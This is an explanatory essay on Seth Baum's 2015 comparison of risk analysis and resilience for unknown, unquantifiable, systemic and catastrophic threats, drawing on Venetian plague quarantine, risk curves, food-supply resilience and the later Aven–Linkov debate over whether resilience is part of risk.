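# Seth Baum on risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable and catastrophic threats

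## The case for resilience over risk analysis, up to 2014

Risk analysis and resilience are two approaches to protecting a system, such as a city, a power grid or human civilization, against events that could harm it. Seth Baum works on global catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that does extreme harm to civilization as a whole, up to human extinction. He co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 and has been its executive director since (*Curriculum Vitae*, 2025). Some researchers had come to favor resilience for threats that are unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, or unlikely but catastrophic. In response, Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, found the two approaches comparably suitable for such threats. However, lowering the probability of the threat may achieve more than raising resilience against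 superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans across most tasks) or extraterrestrials much more powerful than humanity.

### Two paradigms and four kinds of threat

In this debate, a threat is a possible event that could harm a system, and its severity is how much harm it does if it occurs. Under the risk paradigm, analysts assess the probability and severity of possible losses and try to reduce both. A city follows this paradigm when it works out how high storm surges are likely to run and builds its levee to match. Under the resilience paradigm, analysts try to make the system better at absorbing a disturbance, adapting to it and recovering from it, so that critical functions continue. Igor Linkov, a risk analyst with the US Army Corps of Engineers who co-authored several of the papers on the resilience side, gave an example in MPR News' *Ebola battlers can learn from Venice's response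 to black death* (2014). He said it is hard to design an electrical grid that never fails, but most people will tolerate very short blackouts, especially if they have had some training for them.

An unknown threat is one that nobody has identified before it occurs. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, tell of a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox was perfectly safe, because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. A threat is completely unknown only when there is no information about it at all.

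An unquantifiable threat is one that people know about but whose probability or severity they think cannot be put in numbers. A family may know that a distant war could cut off its heating fuel but have no idea how likely that is. A systemic threat strikes several parts of a system or several systems at once, as when a long power cut stops the trains, the water pumps and card payments. An unlikely/catastrophic threat combines low probability with extreme severity. Fire destroys few homes in any year, but a family that loses its home may lose nearly everything. In the 2018 chapter *Resilience to Global Catastrophe*, Baum gives the planetary example of large asteroids and comets, with a collision probability of around one in 500,000 per year. A single threat can belong to all four kinds. Plague in medieval Venice arguably did, which helps explain why both sides used it as a test case.

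### What a risk analysis needs

Kaplan and Garrick were engineering consultants, and their paper appeared in the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. They reduced the subject to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each line of the answer is a triplet, made up of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set:

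R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Suppose a riverside town faces three possible floods. A small one has a yearly probability of 0.1 and would do $1 million of damage, a larger one has a probability of 0.01 and would do $10 million, and the worst has a probability of 0.001 and would do $100 million. Probability times damage is $100,000 a year for each, although the town could pay for the first flood many times over and might not survive the third. For this reason Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula "probability times consequence". They preferred to order the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities, starting with the most severe. For the town, the yearly probability of damage of at least $1 million is 0.111, of at least $10 million 0.011, and of at least $100 million 0.001. These points form a risk curve when plotted, and the curve shows the rare disaster separately,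 which an average does not. When the frequencies are themselves uncertain, a family of curves replaces the single curve, with each one representing a different level of confidence.

The scheme needs a lot of information, and some of it seems to be missing for each of the four kinds of threat. An unknown threat never gets onto the list of scenarios. An unquantifiable threat can be listed, but only with a value missing. A systemic threat is missed if the analyst draws up the list one component at a time. An unlikely/catastrophic threat has seldom or never happened, so there is no record from which to estimate its frequency. In a guide that Linkov co-edited, the International Risk Governance Center (IRGC 2018) later made the same complaint about highly interconnected systems, saying that there is too little data to complete a risk assessment and too little expertise to identify every threat.

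Kaplan and Garrick had anticipated much of this. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accidents at American nuclear plants, had protested that any list of scenarios is finite while the possibilities are infinite, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts have not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded that the list was incomplete but denied that this counted against building reactors, since the analysis of every alternative has the same gap. They also added a line to the list, scenario N + 1, for everything "other". They treated probability as a degree of belief rather than an observed frequency, so it can be used even when data are scarce, which in their view is when it is most needed. There is always one piece of evidence about the "other" category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet, or it would have its own line. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising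 a probability in the light of evidence, turns that fact into an estimate. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current engineering textbook, still teaches both the triplets and the extra line.

The extra line for unlisted accidents is of limited use, because an uneventful record limits the plausible frequency of ordinary surprises but provides little information about very rare ones. Suppose that unlisted accidents arrive at a steady rate φ per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is then e^(−φT). After 1,000 quiet reactor-years, a rate of one in 100 looks untenable, because the chance of such a record would be only about one in 22,000. That chance would be 90 percent at a rate of one in 10,000 and 99.9 percent at one in a million, so the record hardly distinguishes between those two rates. It also provides no information about how severe an unlisted accident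 would be. The advocates of resilience had therefore identified a real gap, though a narrower one than the phrase "not enough data" suggests.

### Resilience as something a system does

Researchers also disagreed about what resilience is. Disasters such as the flooding of New Orleans in 2005, the collapse of mortgage derivatives and the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 had drawn attention to systems in which failures multiply or cascade. Some engineers responded by defining resilience as the probability that conditions carry a system past a tipping point from which it cannot return. In *Integrating risk and resilience approaches to catastrophe management in engineering systems* (2013), Park, Seager and colleagues, including Linkov, objected that this definition turns resilience into one more risk number.

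They started from a loose general meaning, the capacity to adapt to changing conditions without catastrophic loss of form or function, and then made a sharper claim. Resilience, they argued, is not a fixed property that a system has, like the height of a levee. It emerges from what the system does, and what it does is run through four processes again and again. On a river they might look like this:

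- Sensing: gauges upstream show the water rising faster than usual.
- Anticipation: managers work out what that will mean for the towns downstream in a few days' time.
- Learning: the flood behaves differently from the forecast, and they revise their picture of the river.
- Adaptation: they change the plan, perhaps by letting water onto farmland to spare a city.

The last step alters the river, so the first has to begin again.

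Park and colleagues therefore argue that the resilience of a whole system cannot be measured solely by examining its parts. For example, two towns may have identical levees, pumps and sirens, but the same flood could end very differently if engineers in one town can change the plan at midnight while those in the other must wait for a committee. An inventory of equipment would not reveal this difference. Park and colleagues use the management of the 2011 floods in the Mississippi River Basin, a natural system extensively altered by engineering, to illustrate both the successes and the difficulties of managing for resilience. The case suits their purpose because river managers must respond to the actual flood using levees built on earlier judgments about which floods were likely.

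This is a good argument against checklists of components but a weaker one against risk analysis in general. The nuclear studies that Kaplan and Garrick had in mind already used fault trees and event trees, which are diagrams of how separate failures combine. These diagrams poorly represent people who change their minds halfway through an emergency, and the four processes add the most in those cases. Park and colleagues concluded that resilience analysis is "differentiable from, but complementary to, risk analysis".

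### Plague in Venice

The boldest example came a year later, in a 2014 article on Venice that Linkov and several co-authors published in *Environment Systems and Decisions*, the journal that later published Baum's reply. Plague reached the city in 1348, in an epidemic that killed an estimated 30 to 60 percent of Europe's population. Nobody knew what caused it. In *Lessons from History*, a fuller account of the case, Linkov and Trump (2019) list the explanations people gave, including bad air, the alignment of the planets and the anger of God. A risk assessment needs some idea of what causes a disease and how it spreads. Linkov and his co-authors argued that one carried out in fourteenth-century Venice would have produced no useful advice.

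The city still appointed three guardians of public health, who tried one measure after another. Officials stopped incoming ships at the outer islands, questioned the people on board, inspected the cargo and disinfected cloth with vinegar. They adopted quarantine, which Dubrovnik had introduced in 1377, and the waiting period grew to forty days, which gave the practice its name. One island hospital, or lazaretto, took the sick, and a second took people who had been in contact with them but were still well. Doctors wore long coats, gloves and beaked masks, and examined patients with a rod. The masks were based on the mistaken theory that bad air caused disease, but they may have given some protection.

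Linkov and his co-authors sorted these steps into four domains. Venice changed the physical domain by controlling the movement of people and goods, the social domain by altering contact between sick and healthy people, and the information domain by tracking ships and the progress of the disease. In the cognitive domain, which covers how officials made decisions, it set rules and procedures that it could revise as it learned. The authors presented the measures as an early model of resilience management because they targeted the whole city rather than a known cause. They concluded that the measures eventually slowed the plague and arguably stopped it.

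The history does not support so strong a conclusion. The measures came too late for the worst wave, as Linkov and Trump acknowledge, and the city refined them over centuries in which much else changed. The outbreaks of 1575–77 and 1630–31 each killed roughly a quarter or more of the city's people, which is hard to reconcile with Linkov and Trump's statement that Venice and its territories afterwards suffered only relatively minor epidemics. The officials also had some idea of the threat. MPR News reported that they worked on the loose assumption that plague passed by contact, which is a rough answer to the question of what can happen. Stopping a ship at an outer island also makes an outbreak less likely, so Baum would count quarantine as both risk management and resilience management. The more modest lesson, which is still useful, is that a government can take sensible system-wide measures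 with a very partial understanding of the threat, provided that it watches the results.

The authors called for a comprehensive framework for managing both risk and resilience, which would include resilience assessment without abandoning risk assessment. Linkov made the same argument in his interview, published during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. He said that levees and sea walls have their place, but that governments should also identify vulnerable people in advance, plan evacuations and decide how they will communicate with the public.

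Linkov, Bridges, Creutzig and several colleagues (2014) went a little further in tone in *Changing the resilience paradigm*, a short commentary in *Nature Climate Change*. They wrote that resilience management "goes beyond risk management" in addressing the complexity of large integrated systems and the uncertainty of future threats, especially those from climate change. The commentary grew out of a February 2014 workshop at the Canadian embassy in Berlin on how risk and resilience assessment could guide policy. The Society for Risk Analysis helped pay for the workshop, which suggests that the debate was within one profession more than between two professions.

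### Measures that need no named threat

Planners who cannot predict a threat can still work out what a system will need whatever happens. A household that stores food, water and medical supplies is better prepared for a flood, a strike or an epidemic, without having to predict which will occur. Storing supplies is a general resilience measure, meaning that it helps against many threats, including ones that nobody has identified. Baum credits Karim Jebari, a researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, with extending this idea to civilization as a whole.

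Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, wrote about "black swan extinction events", unforeseen events that could end humanity. He argued that neither probabilistic risk analysis nor any decision theory with a fixed list of outcomes can deal with them properly. He took two rules of thumb from his remedy, which he called engineering safety. The first is to use a safety factor. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tons, engineers may limit the load to 50 or even 10, as a margin against whatever the calculations missed. The second is to use a series of safety barriers, each independent of the others and sufficient alone. A medieval fortress, for example, had a moat, high walls, boiling oil and sometimes a secret way out for the nobility.

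Applied to humanity, the first rule favors a large, widely dispersed population with every kind of diversity, since nobody can tell in advance which kind will matter. The second led Jebari to propose underground refuges that would be isolated, self-sufficient and continuously occupied, because people who rushed in at the last moment might bring a dormant infection. He estimated that a Moon colony of 80 people, the number he took as the minimum for the species to persist, would cost very roughly $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year to run. He argued that refuges on Earth could offer similar protection for a fraction of that.

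Such measures are appealing because they largely avoid the first of Kaplan and Garrick's questions. But calling a measure general requires a rough guess about what most threats will be like. A bridge with a tenfold margin on its load still falls if a ship destroys a pier, and a refuge saves people only from catastrophes that leave the refuge standing. Jebari claimed only that general measures would protect in a wide range of scenarios, and he thought work on particular dangers, such as preventing nuclear proliferation, was certainly worth pursuing as well.

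### "Complementary" or "better suited"

Baum later described this literature in stronger terms than most of it used. In the annotated bibliography to his 2018 chapter, he wrote that Park and colleagues consider the resilience paradigm "better suited than the risk paradigm" to highly uncertain threats. Their own summary calls the two kinds of analysis complementary and does not rank them. A planner with a limited budget who accepts Baum's version will cut risk analysis first, while one who accepts theirs will try to keep some of each. The idea that the two belong together was already familiar in American disaster policy. The National Academies' *Disaster Resilience* (2012) treats understanding and managing risk as essential steps toward resilience. Baum's wording is closer to the Venice article, which did say that risk assessment would have failed against one terrible and poorly understood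 threat where system-wide measures worked.

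## Baum's 2015 argument

Baum considered the four kinds of threat one at a time and concluded that the risk and resilience paradigms are "comparably suitable" for all of them. He argued that planners almost always have some information about unknown and unquantifiable threats, which is enough to use both paradigms. Practitioners of either paradigm sometimes neglect systemic and unlikely/catastrophic threats, but he attributed this to flaws in their work rather than in the paradigm.

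In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim asks whether growing technical complexity could cause civilization to collapse. He cites Baum for the view that risk-based analysis is limited and that resilience is useful where a risk is unknown or unquantifiable, but omits Baum's view that risk analysis is also useful in those cases.

### Unknown threats

Baum concedes that risk analysis is impossible when a threat is completely unknown before it occurs, and he adds that resilience analysis is impossible then too. But he thinks threats are rarely completely unknown. The people of Venice, for example, did not know that a bacterium caused plague, but they knew that something was spreading the disease.

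Some resilience researchers would not accept that resilience analysis fails along with risk analysis. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), a paper on how researchers define and measure resilience, treats it as a capacity of the system. On this view, an assessment should not depend on any specific disruption or on what has happened to the system. An engineer can assess a hospital without naming a threat, by measuring how long its generators run and how quickly staff can move patients. Baum's "impossible" then looks too strong, although the measurements alone do not show whether the capacity will be useful. Generators that run for a week help in a storm but not in an epidemic that fills every bed. As with Jebari's refuges, calling the hospital resilient in general requires a rough guess about the threats to come, and a risk analyst could start from the same guess.

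Partial information can be useful even if some of it is wrong. Tognotti (2013), in *Lessons from the History of Quarantine, from Plague to Influenza A*, describes how the captain of a suspect ship had to speak to Venetian health officials through a window. This precaution was based on the same mistaken theory of bad air as the doctors' masks, but the distance kept the officials from breathing in infected droplets. The forty-day wait happened to be longer than the incubation period of plague, and it gave infected fleas time to die.

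Officials were less lucky with cholera, which reached Europe in 1830. They used essentially the same measures as against plague, but Tognotti judges quarantine almost irrelevant as a primary defense against cholera. Yet they knew roughly what the Venetians had known, that a disease was spreading and killing people. Such information lets people start planning under either paradigm, as Baum says, but it does not ensure that the plan fits the threat.

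### When Venice began to quarantine

Venice is a weaker example of an unknown threat than it first appears, because the city adopted quarantine long after plague had become a known threat. The disease arrived in the winter of 1347–48. Some Mediterranean and Adriatic ports soon turned away ships from stricken areas, but *Osler and the Infected Letter*, an article on medical history, dates Venice's formal exclusion of "infected and suspected ships" to 1374. History Walks Venice's *A chronology of the black plague in Venice* dates the city's first attempt at prevention to 1400, when the Senate barred ships from Ragusa, now Dubrovnik.

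The Venetian lagoon's first permanent plague hospital dates from 1423. In *A sense of time*, the historian Stevens Crawshaw (2021) credits its foundation with enabling Venice to use quarantine as a permanent, preventive policy. According to *Preventive Measures against Pandemics from the Beginning of Civilization to Nowadays*, the Senate extended the waiting period to forty days in 1448, a century after the first outbreak.

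By 1423 plague had returned seven times, or about once a decade, according to History Walks Venice, so a senator voting for the hospital that year could expect another wave within about ten years. This supports Baum's point that people usually have some information, but it undercuts his suggestion that Venice shows each paradigm working against an unknown threat. In 1348, when plague was new to the city, Venice had three emergency officials and no quarantine system. It learned from a series of disasters that it survived, and humanity may not be able to learn this way from a threat to the whole species.

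### Unquantifiable threats

Baum treats unquantifiable threats in the same way. A threat would be completely unquantifiable only if there were no information about its probability or severity, and people can usually put at least a rough number on it. The Venetians lacked modern epidemiology but knew that plague was killing many people, and in time they also counted the deaths. Stevens Crawshaw describes how the health office posted the daily deaths every Sunday at the Rialto and St Mark's. During the epidemic of 1575–77, deaths rose from between four and eight a day in the first autumn to about 100 a day the following July.

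The next example is invented and is not Baum's. A severe solar storm would do $100 million of damage to a city's power grid. Experts agree only that the yearly probability of such a storm is between 0.1 and 10 percent. The expected loss, which is probability times damage, is therefore between $0.1 million and $10 million a year. Spare transformers would cut the damage by 20 to 60 percent. For the same price, the city could replace its old water mains, whose regular bursts reliably cost it $2 million a year.

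| Yearly probability of the storm | Expected yearly loss without spares | Yearly saving from spare transformers | Yearly saving from new water mains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 million | $0.02–0.06 million | $2 million |
| 1% | $1 million | $0.2–0.6 million | $2 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $2–6 million | $2 million |

The spare transformers lower the expected loss at every probability in the range, so the city knows that they help without knowing how likely the storm is. Baum wrote in 2018 that analysts can presumably show at least that a measure lowers the risk rather than raising it. This is a fair reply to anyone who would abandon numbers because they are imprecise.

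The city still does not know which project to fund. If the probability is 0.1 percent, the water mains save more than thirty times as much as the transformers. If it is 10 percent, the transformers save at least as much as the mains, and perhaps three times as much. Switching to the resilience paradigm does not help, because the city can know that spare transformers make the grid more resilient without knowing how they compare with the mains.

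From the rough numbers, a planner can at least see that the yearly probability of such a storm is the fact worth finding out. Even if the transformers cut the damage by 60 percent, they save more than the mains only when that probability is above about 3.3 percent, or once in thirty years. Good evidence that such storms are rarer than that would settle the choice in favor of the mains. Baum's argument therefore justifies doing the analysis, but a planner may need much better information before using it to guide a budget.

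*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) offers a different approach to threats of ruin, meaning harm with no recovery. Complexity limits what observation can reveal, so some systemic risks will stay unknown, and the absence of ruin so far is no reason to dismiss the threat. The essential question is whether global harm is possible, which an analyst can answer by studying how harm would spread through the system's connections, without computing a probability.

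This is closer to Baum's view than it seems, because knowing that harm could be global is already a rough estimate of severity. But the test has only two possible results, and every threat that could ruin humanity gets the same one. It doesn't help someone decide whether to work on AI or on extraterrestrials, whereas even a crude comparison of probabilities would.

### Systemic threats

When risk analysts miss a systemic threat because they examine one component at a time, Baum considers this an error in their practice, and says that some resilience practice makes it too. Manheim's paper contains a good illustration of each. A modern farm depends on satellite positioning, specialized chips, internet connections and remote servers. If a system needs all of its N components, and component i fails with probability Fᵢ independently of the others, then the probability that the system fails is:

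1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If ten components each have an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 40 percent. An analyst who checks the components separately sees ten small risks and misses the larger combined risk, but can correct this mistake with ordinary probability theory.

Manheim observes that engineers optimize resilience too, building in just enough backup to reach a planned level of reliability against the faults they expect. This leaves the system fragile when an unexpected fault occurs. The formula assumes independent failures, but in a cascade one failure causes the next. Baum is right that the risk paradigm has room for systemic threats, but Manheim regards estimating systemic risks to human survival as an open problem.

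Baum uses Venice's quarantine of incoming ships as an example of a systemic response that belongs to both the risk and resilience paradigms. The system of islands used to keep plague out also housed sick residents, which helped the city absorb an outbreak once it had begun.

The evidence from Venice supports Baum's double classification, but quarantine may have done more to lower the probability of an outbreak than to build resilience. According to History Walks Venice, the epidemics of 1575 and 1630 reached the city from the mainland, not the sea. Once plague was inside, strict quarantine did not prevent a heavy death toll in either epidemic. In *Quarantine as filter*, Vianello, Tykot and colleagues (2026) think the system was effective later, when it dampened the impact of the Neapolitan plague of 1656–58. Even the sea defenses took a long time to work, if they were what worked, since plague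 struck Venice at least five more times between 1428 and 1489.

### Unlikely catastrophes and the defense of a paradigm

Baum makes the same reply about unlikely/catastrophic threats. Risk and resilience analysts do sometimes neglect them, but he again considers this an error of practice. He points to some risk analysts who have paid these threats particular attention, especially in the large literature on global catastrophic risk.

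This defense could protect any paradigm, since no failure can count against a paradigm that gets credit for every success while the analyst gets blamed for every failure. One way to test the defense is to ask whether a competent analyst who followed the paradigm's rules would still make the mistake. Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios can include a power cut that stops the trains and the water pumps together, so an analyst who leaves it out has applied the method badly. Their risk curve also shows rare disasters separately. But an analyst whose rule is to rank threats by expected loss alone may rank a tiny chance of losing everything below a regular nuisance. In that case the rule causes the neglect, and following it more carefully would not help.

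*The need for a new narrative on risk* makes a more radical criticism, suggesting that the idea of risk, as people have developed it over several centuries, may not suit systemic and cascading threats. It objects that people have refined the idea to achieve precision and accuracy, which these threats do not allow. Baum has an answer to that, since imprecise numbers can still be useful. It also objects that current risk assessments implicitly trade existential risks off against other objectives, which nobody should do. Baum cannot blame bad practice for this, because even a competent analyst who put extinction and lost income on one scale would be making that trade. Refusing to trade is not easy either, because a government still has to decide how much to spend on watching for asteroids and how much on hospitals.

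A mayor choosing an approach for a city will also want to know how ordinary staff are likely to use it, which a few excellent studies do not show. If most risk assessments overlooked cascades and most resilience plans did not, the mayor would have a good reason to prefer resilience, even though practitioners of both approaches could have avoided the mistake. To settle the matter, someone would have to count how often each group makes it.

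### Superintelligent AI and powerful extraterrestrials

Baum's other two examples are superintelligent AI and powerful extraterrestrials. People know less about either threat than the Venetians knew about plague, and the risks are harder to quantify, though he thinks it is still possible. For example, AI appears more probable than extraterrestrials because humans are working on AI. He describes both threats as possibly unlikely but certainly catastrophic. Humanity can do little to become more resilient to an AI or extraterrestrial vastly more powerful than itself, so reducing the probability of the threat may be more effective.

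The pessimism about resilience makes sense given how resilience normally works. A city survives a flood because the water eventually goes down and people can then repair the damage. A much more capable opponent might not go away, and might interfere with the repairs. Unlike an asteroid, it could also look for the refuges that Jebari proposed. This reasoning depends on the opponent being "vastly more powerful", since people would have a better chance of resisting a weaker one and recovering.

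In a second invented example, severity is nearly fixed. A dam stands above a town, and its collapse would do $100 million of damage. The yearly probability is again somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent. Emergency supplies would reduce the damage by only 1 percent, because the water would destroy almost everything, so they would save between $1,000 and $100,000 a year. Keeping the reservoir lower would halve the probability of a collapse, saving between $50,000 and $5 million a year. Lowering the reservoir saves fifty times as much as the supplies at any given probability, so the town, unlike the city in the solar storm example, can rank its two measures without knowing how likely the disaster is. If nothing could reduce the damage, only measures that cut the probability would help.

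These examples are hard to reconcile with the claim that the paradigms are comparably suitable. Baum says that the threats from AI and extraterrestrials are "less well suited to the resilience paradigm". The two statements are compatible if suitability means only that planners can use the paradigm. A resilience analyst could study the dam competently and conclude that the town can do almost nothing to withstand a collapse. A risk analyst would reach the same conclusion about the damage but would also consider how to reduce the probability of a collapse. The risk paradigm is therefore more useful for threats of this sort, so "comparably suitable" is best read as a claim about the four kinds of threat in general, not about every threat within them.

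Baum's comparison of the two probabilities is sensible but incomplete. Work on AI makes it more likely that someone will build a superintelligence, but does not by itself show that the superintelligence would be harmful. The probability of a catastrophe is the probability that the powerful being arrives multiplied by the probability that it then does extreme harm. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving, and that powerful extraterrestrials have a 0.1 percent chance of arriving and would certainly cause disaster. AI would still be the more probable catastrophe if its chance of causing disaster on arrival were above 0.2 percent. A large enough gap in the chance of arrival can therefore support Baum's ranking even when people disagree widely about how dangerous AI would be.

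How far people can lower each probability also matters. *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* discusses the worry that messages sent into space could attract the attention of aliens. Not sending any is one way to reduce the probability, but people have no influence over whether a powerful civilization exists within reach or has already noticed the Earth. If silence reduced the probability by only 1 percent, it would achieve no more than a stockpile that reduced the severity by 1 percent. A superintelligence, by contrast, would exist only if people built it or built the systems that led to it. The human effort that makes AI the more probable threat therefore gives people more opportunities to prevent it.

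## The dispute after 2015 over how risk and resilience relate

After 2015 the argument shifted from whether the risk or resilience paradigm suits a given threat to whether the two are separate. Baum's 2018 chapter appeared in a guide to resilience from the International Risk Governance Center. It also included a paper by two risk scientists who treat resilience as part of risk, and an introduction by researchers who treat it as a different approach.

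### Resilience as a cut in severity

Baum proposed that analysts treat a resilience measure as a policy that lowers the severity of an event if it occurs. For example, a grain reserve that would halve the deaths from a failed harvest would halve its severity. The size of the effect may be uncertain, but he thinks risk analysis can handle imprecise numbers. Risk analysis also covers measures that make the event less likely, which a planner who thinks only about coping and recovery could overlook.

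Whether a measure lowers severity or probability depends on which event the analyst is assessing. In the definition Baum uses, a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of civilization and may push it into a different state, such as collapse. Suppose a volcanic eruption ruins two harvests. A large food reserve reduces the harm, so it lowers the severity of eruptions. It may also keep civilization from collapsing, in which case it lowers the probability of global catastrophe, even though volcanoes erupt as often as before. Risk analysts can record the benefit either way, which supports Baum's view that resilience fits within risk analysis.

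Switching to the resilience paradigm does not solve the shortage of evidence. Modern global civilization has never collapsed, so there is no direct measure of how large a shock it could withstand. Even the minimum size at which an isolated population is likely to survive for many generations is very uncertain, and Baum cites estimates from 150 to 40,000 people.

Baum also concedes that researchers on global catastrophic risk often neglect resilience. Few of them come from fields where resilience is prominent, and most concentrate on preventing catastrophes rather than responding to them. In a note on the chapter, Baum wrote that the resilience paradigm "has much to offer" this field. The risk paradigm already includes severity, but the people who use it have paid little attention to ways of reducing severity. A separate resilience paradigm can therefore be useful for drawing attention to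 them, even if risk analysis could in principle cover them too.

### Sharing a budget between food and prevention

A study of food supplies shows how planners might combine the two. Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues (2015), in *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes*, considered nuclear wars, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts, all of which can fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight. They defined resilience as the food available divided by the food people need:

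R = (stockpiles + harvests + alternative foods) / (number of people × calories per person)

There is enough food when R is at least 1. The world's food stocks would last an estimated four to seven months, while a nuclear or volcanic winter could disrupt farming for years. Feeding crops to people instead of livestock and biofuel plants could provide calories for four billion more people in normal times, though fewer after a catastrophe. The alternative foods, such as mushrooms that can grow on wood and bacteria that can live on natural gas, need no sunlight.

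In an illustrative scenario, farm output falls to 25 percent of what people need and then recovers by five percentage points a year. The yearly shortages add up to six years of food, about 12 times current stocks. If alternative foods could fill most of the gap by the second year, the world would need a stockpile of slightly more than one year's food, about double what it has. Research on alternative foods could therefore be a better investment than a larger stockpile.

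Baum and colleagues concluded that trying to maximize food resilience would be unwise. A government could spend almost without limit on stockpiles, leaving less for other goals such as preventing the catastrophe. Building stocks quickly could also take food from people who needed it, at a time when about 805 million already had too little. The best mix would include some resilience and some prevention.

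They contrasted this with calls by Park, Linkov and their co-authors to prioritize resilience under uncertainty. But those researchers had also recommended keeping risk analysis, so the point limits their advice more than it refutes it.

The right balance between prevention and preparation varies by threat. Supervolcanoes erupt roughly once in 100,000 years, and people cannot readily prevent an eruption, so preparation is nearly all they can do. Governments can do a lot to prevent nuclear war. Baum and colleagues considered a yearly probability between one in 10,000 and one in 100 reasonable for such a war. A food reserve would help after either event, so judging it against one threat at a time would understate its value.

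Coping well with small crises may also make people overconfident about large ones. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the world's food trade as resilient to minor disruptions but vulnerable to major ones. A country that has always made up for poor harvests with imports has little evidence that it could do so when harvests fail everywhere.

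### Whether resilience is part of risk

Terje Aven of the University of Stavanger in Norway has argued most persistently that risk already includes resilience. Aven and Thekdi, in *The Importance of Resilience-Based Strategies in Risk Analysis, and Vice Versa*, wrote the relationship as:

Risk = (A, C, U) = (A, U) + (C, U | A)

Here A stands for the events that may occur, C for their consequences and U for uncertainty, and the vertical bar means "given". For a riverside hospital, (A, U) is the uncertainty about whether a flood will come. The other part, (C, U | A), is the uncertainty about what a flood would do to the hospital, including how soon the wards could reopen. Aven and Thekdi identify this part with resilience. More precisely, it is the risk that remains because the system is not fully resilient, so it shrinks as resilience improves.

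The plus sign means that the two parts together make up the risk. The parts are descriptions rather than quantities, so they are not added arithmetically. When numbers are available, an analyst would usually multiply them. If a flood has a yearly probability of 2 percent and would close the hospital for 50 days, the expected loss is one day a year. Moving the generators upstairs might reduce the closure to ten days, and the expected loss to a fifth of a day a year, without making a flood less likely.

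U covers more than probability. Two engineers might both put the chance of a flood at 2 percent, one using a century of river records and the other guessing. Aven and Thekdi want analysts to report both the probability and the strength of the knowledge behind it. This makes their idea of risk broader than the calculation that many resilience researchers criticized.

They give two main reasons why resilience planners still need to think about risk. The first is that studying events can reveal their causes and suggest better measures, as when doctors learn why a particular infection occurs rather than only strengthening the body against infections in general. The second is that budgets are limited. Suppose a system copes well with event A1 but badly with A2, and A1 is about a million times as likely. An expensive measure against A2 would greatly improve resilience to that event but hardly change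 the overall risk. It might still be worth buying, but a planner who ignored likelihood would not see how little it reduced the overall risk.

This judgment can be rough. In a University of Stavanger podcast (2025), Aven gave the example of saying that a scenario's probability is below 1 percent but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Such a statement could be enough to rule out spending most of a budget on A2, though it would not be enough to choose between the transformers and water mains in the earlier example.

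In *The Call for a Shift from Risk to Resilience*, Aven (2019) applied the same reasoning to a slogan that had spread through international organizations with support from former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon. He argued that calling for a shift from risk to resilience makes sense only if it means giving resilience more weight, not replacing risk analysis.

### The case for keeping them apart

Aven (2021), in *On Some Foundational Issues Concerning the Relationship Between Risk and Resilience*, responds to what he calls the "resilience school". In his account, its members define risk as the change in a system's critical functions that an event causes, leaving out the recovery. They can then treat risk and resilience as separate concepts, or risk as one aspect of resilience. Aven objects that recovery is also part of risk. If a storm cut off all the power in two towns, and engineers restored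 it within an hour in one but only after a month in the other, most people would say the second town had faced the greater risk, even though both had lost the same function.

Linkov has continued to defend the distinction. In Climate Foresight's *From risk to resilience*, he says that people manage risk by lowering the probability of events and manage resilience by ensuring that the whole system recovers. He recommends probabilistic methods for managing risk and network science, which studies how the parts of a system connect, for managing resilience. This division leaves out measures that limit the initial damage, such as stronger roofs, which Baum and Aven would count as reducing risk.

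The practical case for separating resilience from risk is stronger than the definitions suggest. Linkov, Florin and Trump (2018), in *An Introduction to 2nd Volume of the Resource Guide on Resilience*, accept risk assessment as the best approach when data are plentiful and the threats are well understood, but they point out that preparing every mile of coast for a Category 5 hurricane would be ruinously expensive. An agency could instead identify the functions whose loss would do the most harm, such as hospital power, and install backups that restore them quickly. It could start without estimating how often such a hurricane will strike.

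Linkov, Trump and Keisler (2018) call for separation in their title, *Risk and resilience must be independently managed*. A separate office could at least protect recovery planning from staff who care mainly about prevention, and Baum's remarks about his own field suggest this danger is real. Aven himself notes in the podcast that the international risk management standard ISO 31000 does not address resilience.

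Logan, Aven and colleagues (2022) reply in *Risk science offers an integrated approach to resilience* that calls to manage risk and resilience separately rest on outdated ideas about risk science. They may be right about current theory, but an official who follows an established standard may still be using the older ideas.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *The Need to Reconcile Concepts that Characterize Systems Facing Threats* (2021) analyzes expert interviews on nine related concepts and finds no consensus on how to use them. Resilience is part of risk if risk is defined to include recovery; otherwise the two can be separate. Choosing a definition does not determine how much an agency should spend on recovery, or whether it needs to judge the likelihood of a threat before spending anything.

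### Preparing for a threat nobody has identified

Aven and Thekdi concede to the resilience school that a manager can add redundancy, meaning spare parts or backup systems, without knowing which events might occur or how likely they are. This point casts doubt on Baum's claim that neither the risk paradigm nor the resilience paradigm can handle a completely unknown threat.

The claim is easier to defend if it is read as a claim about analysis. A second power line adds to a hospital's general resilience, but nobody can work out how well the hospital would cope with a particular threat they know nothing about. In Aven and Thekdi's notation, one cannot assess C given A without knowing something about A. In his 2018 chapter, Baum says that refuges could protect people in "surprise" scenarios that nobody has imagined, so he evidently accepts that general measures can help.

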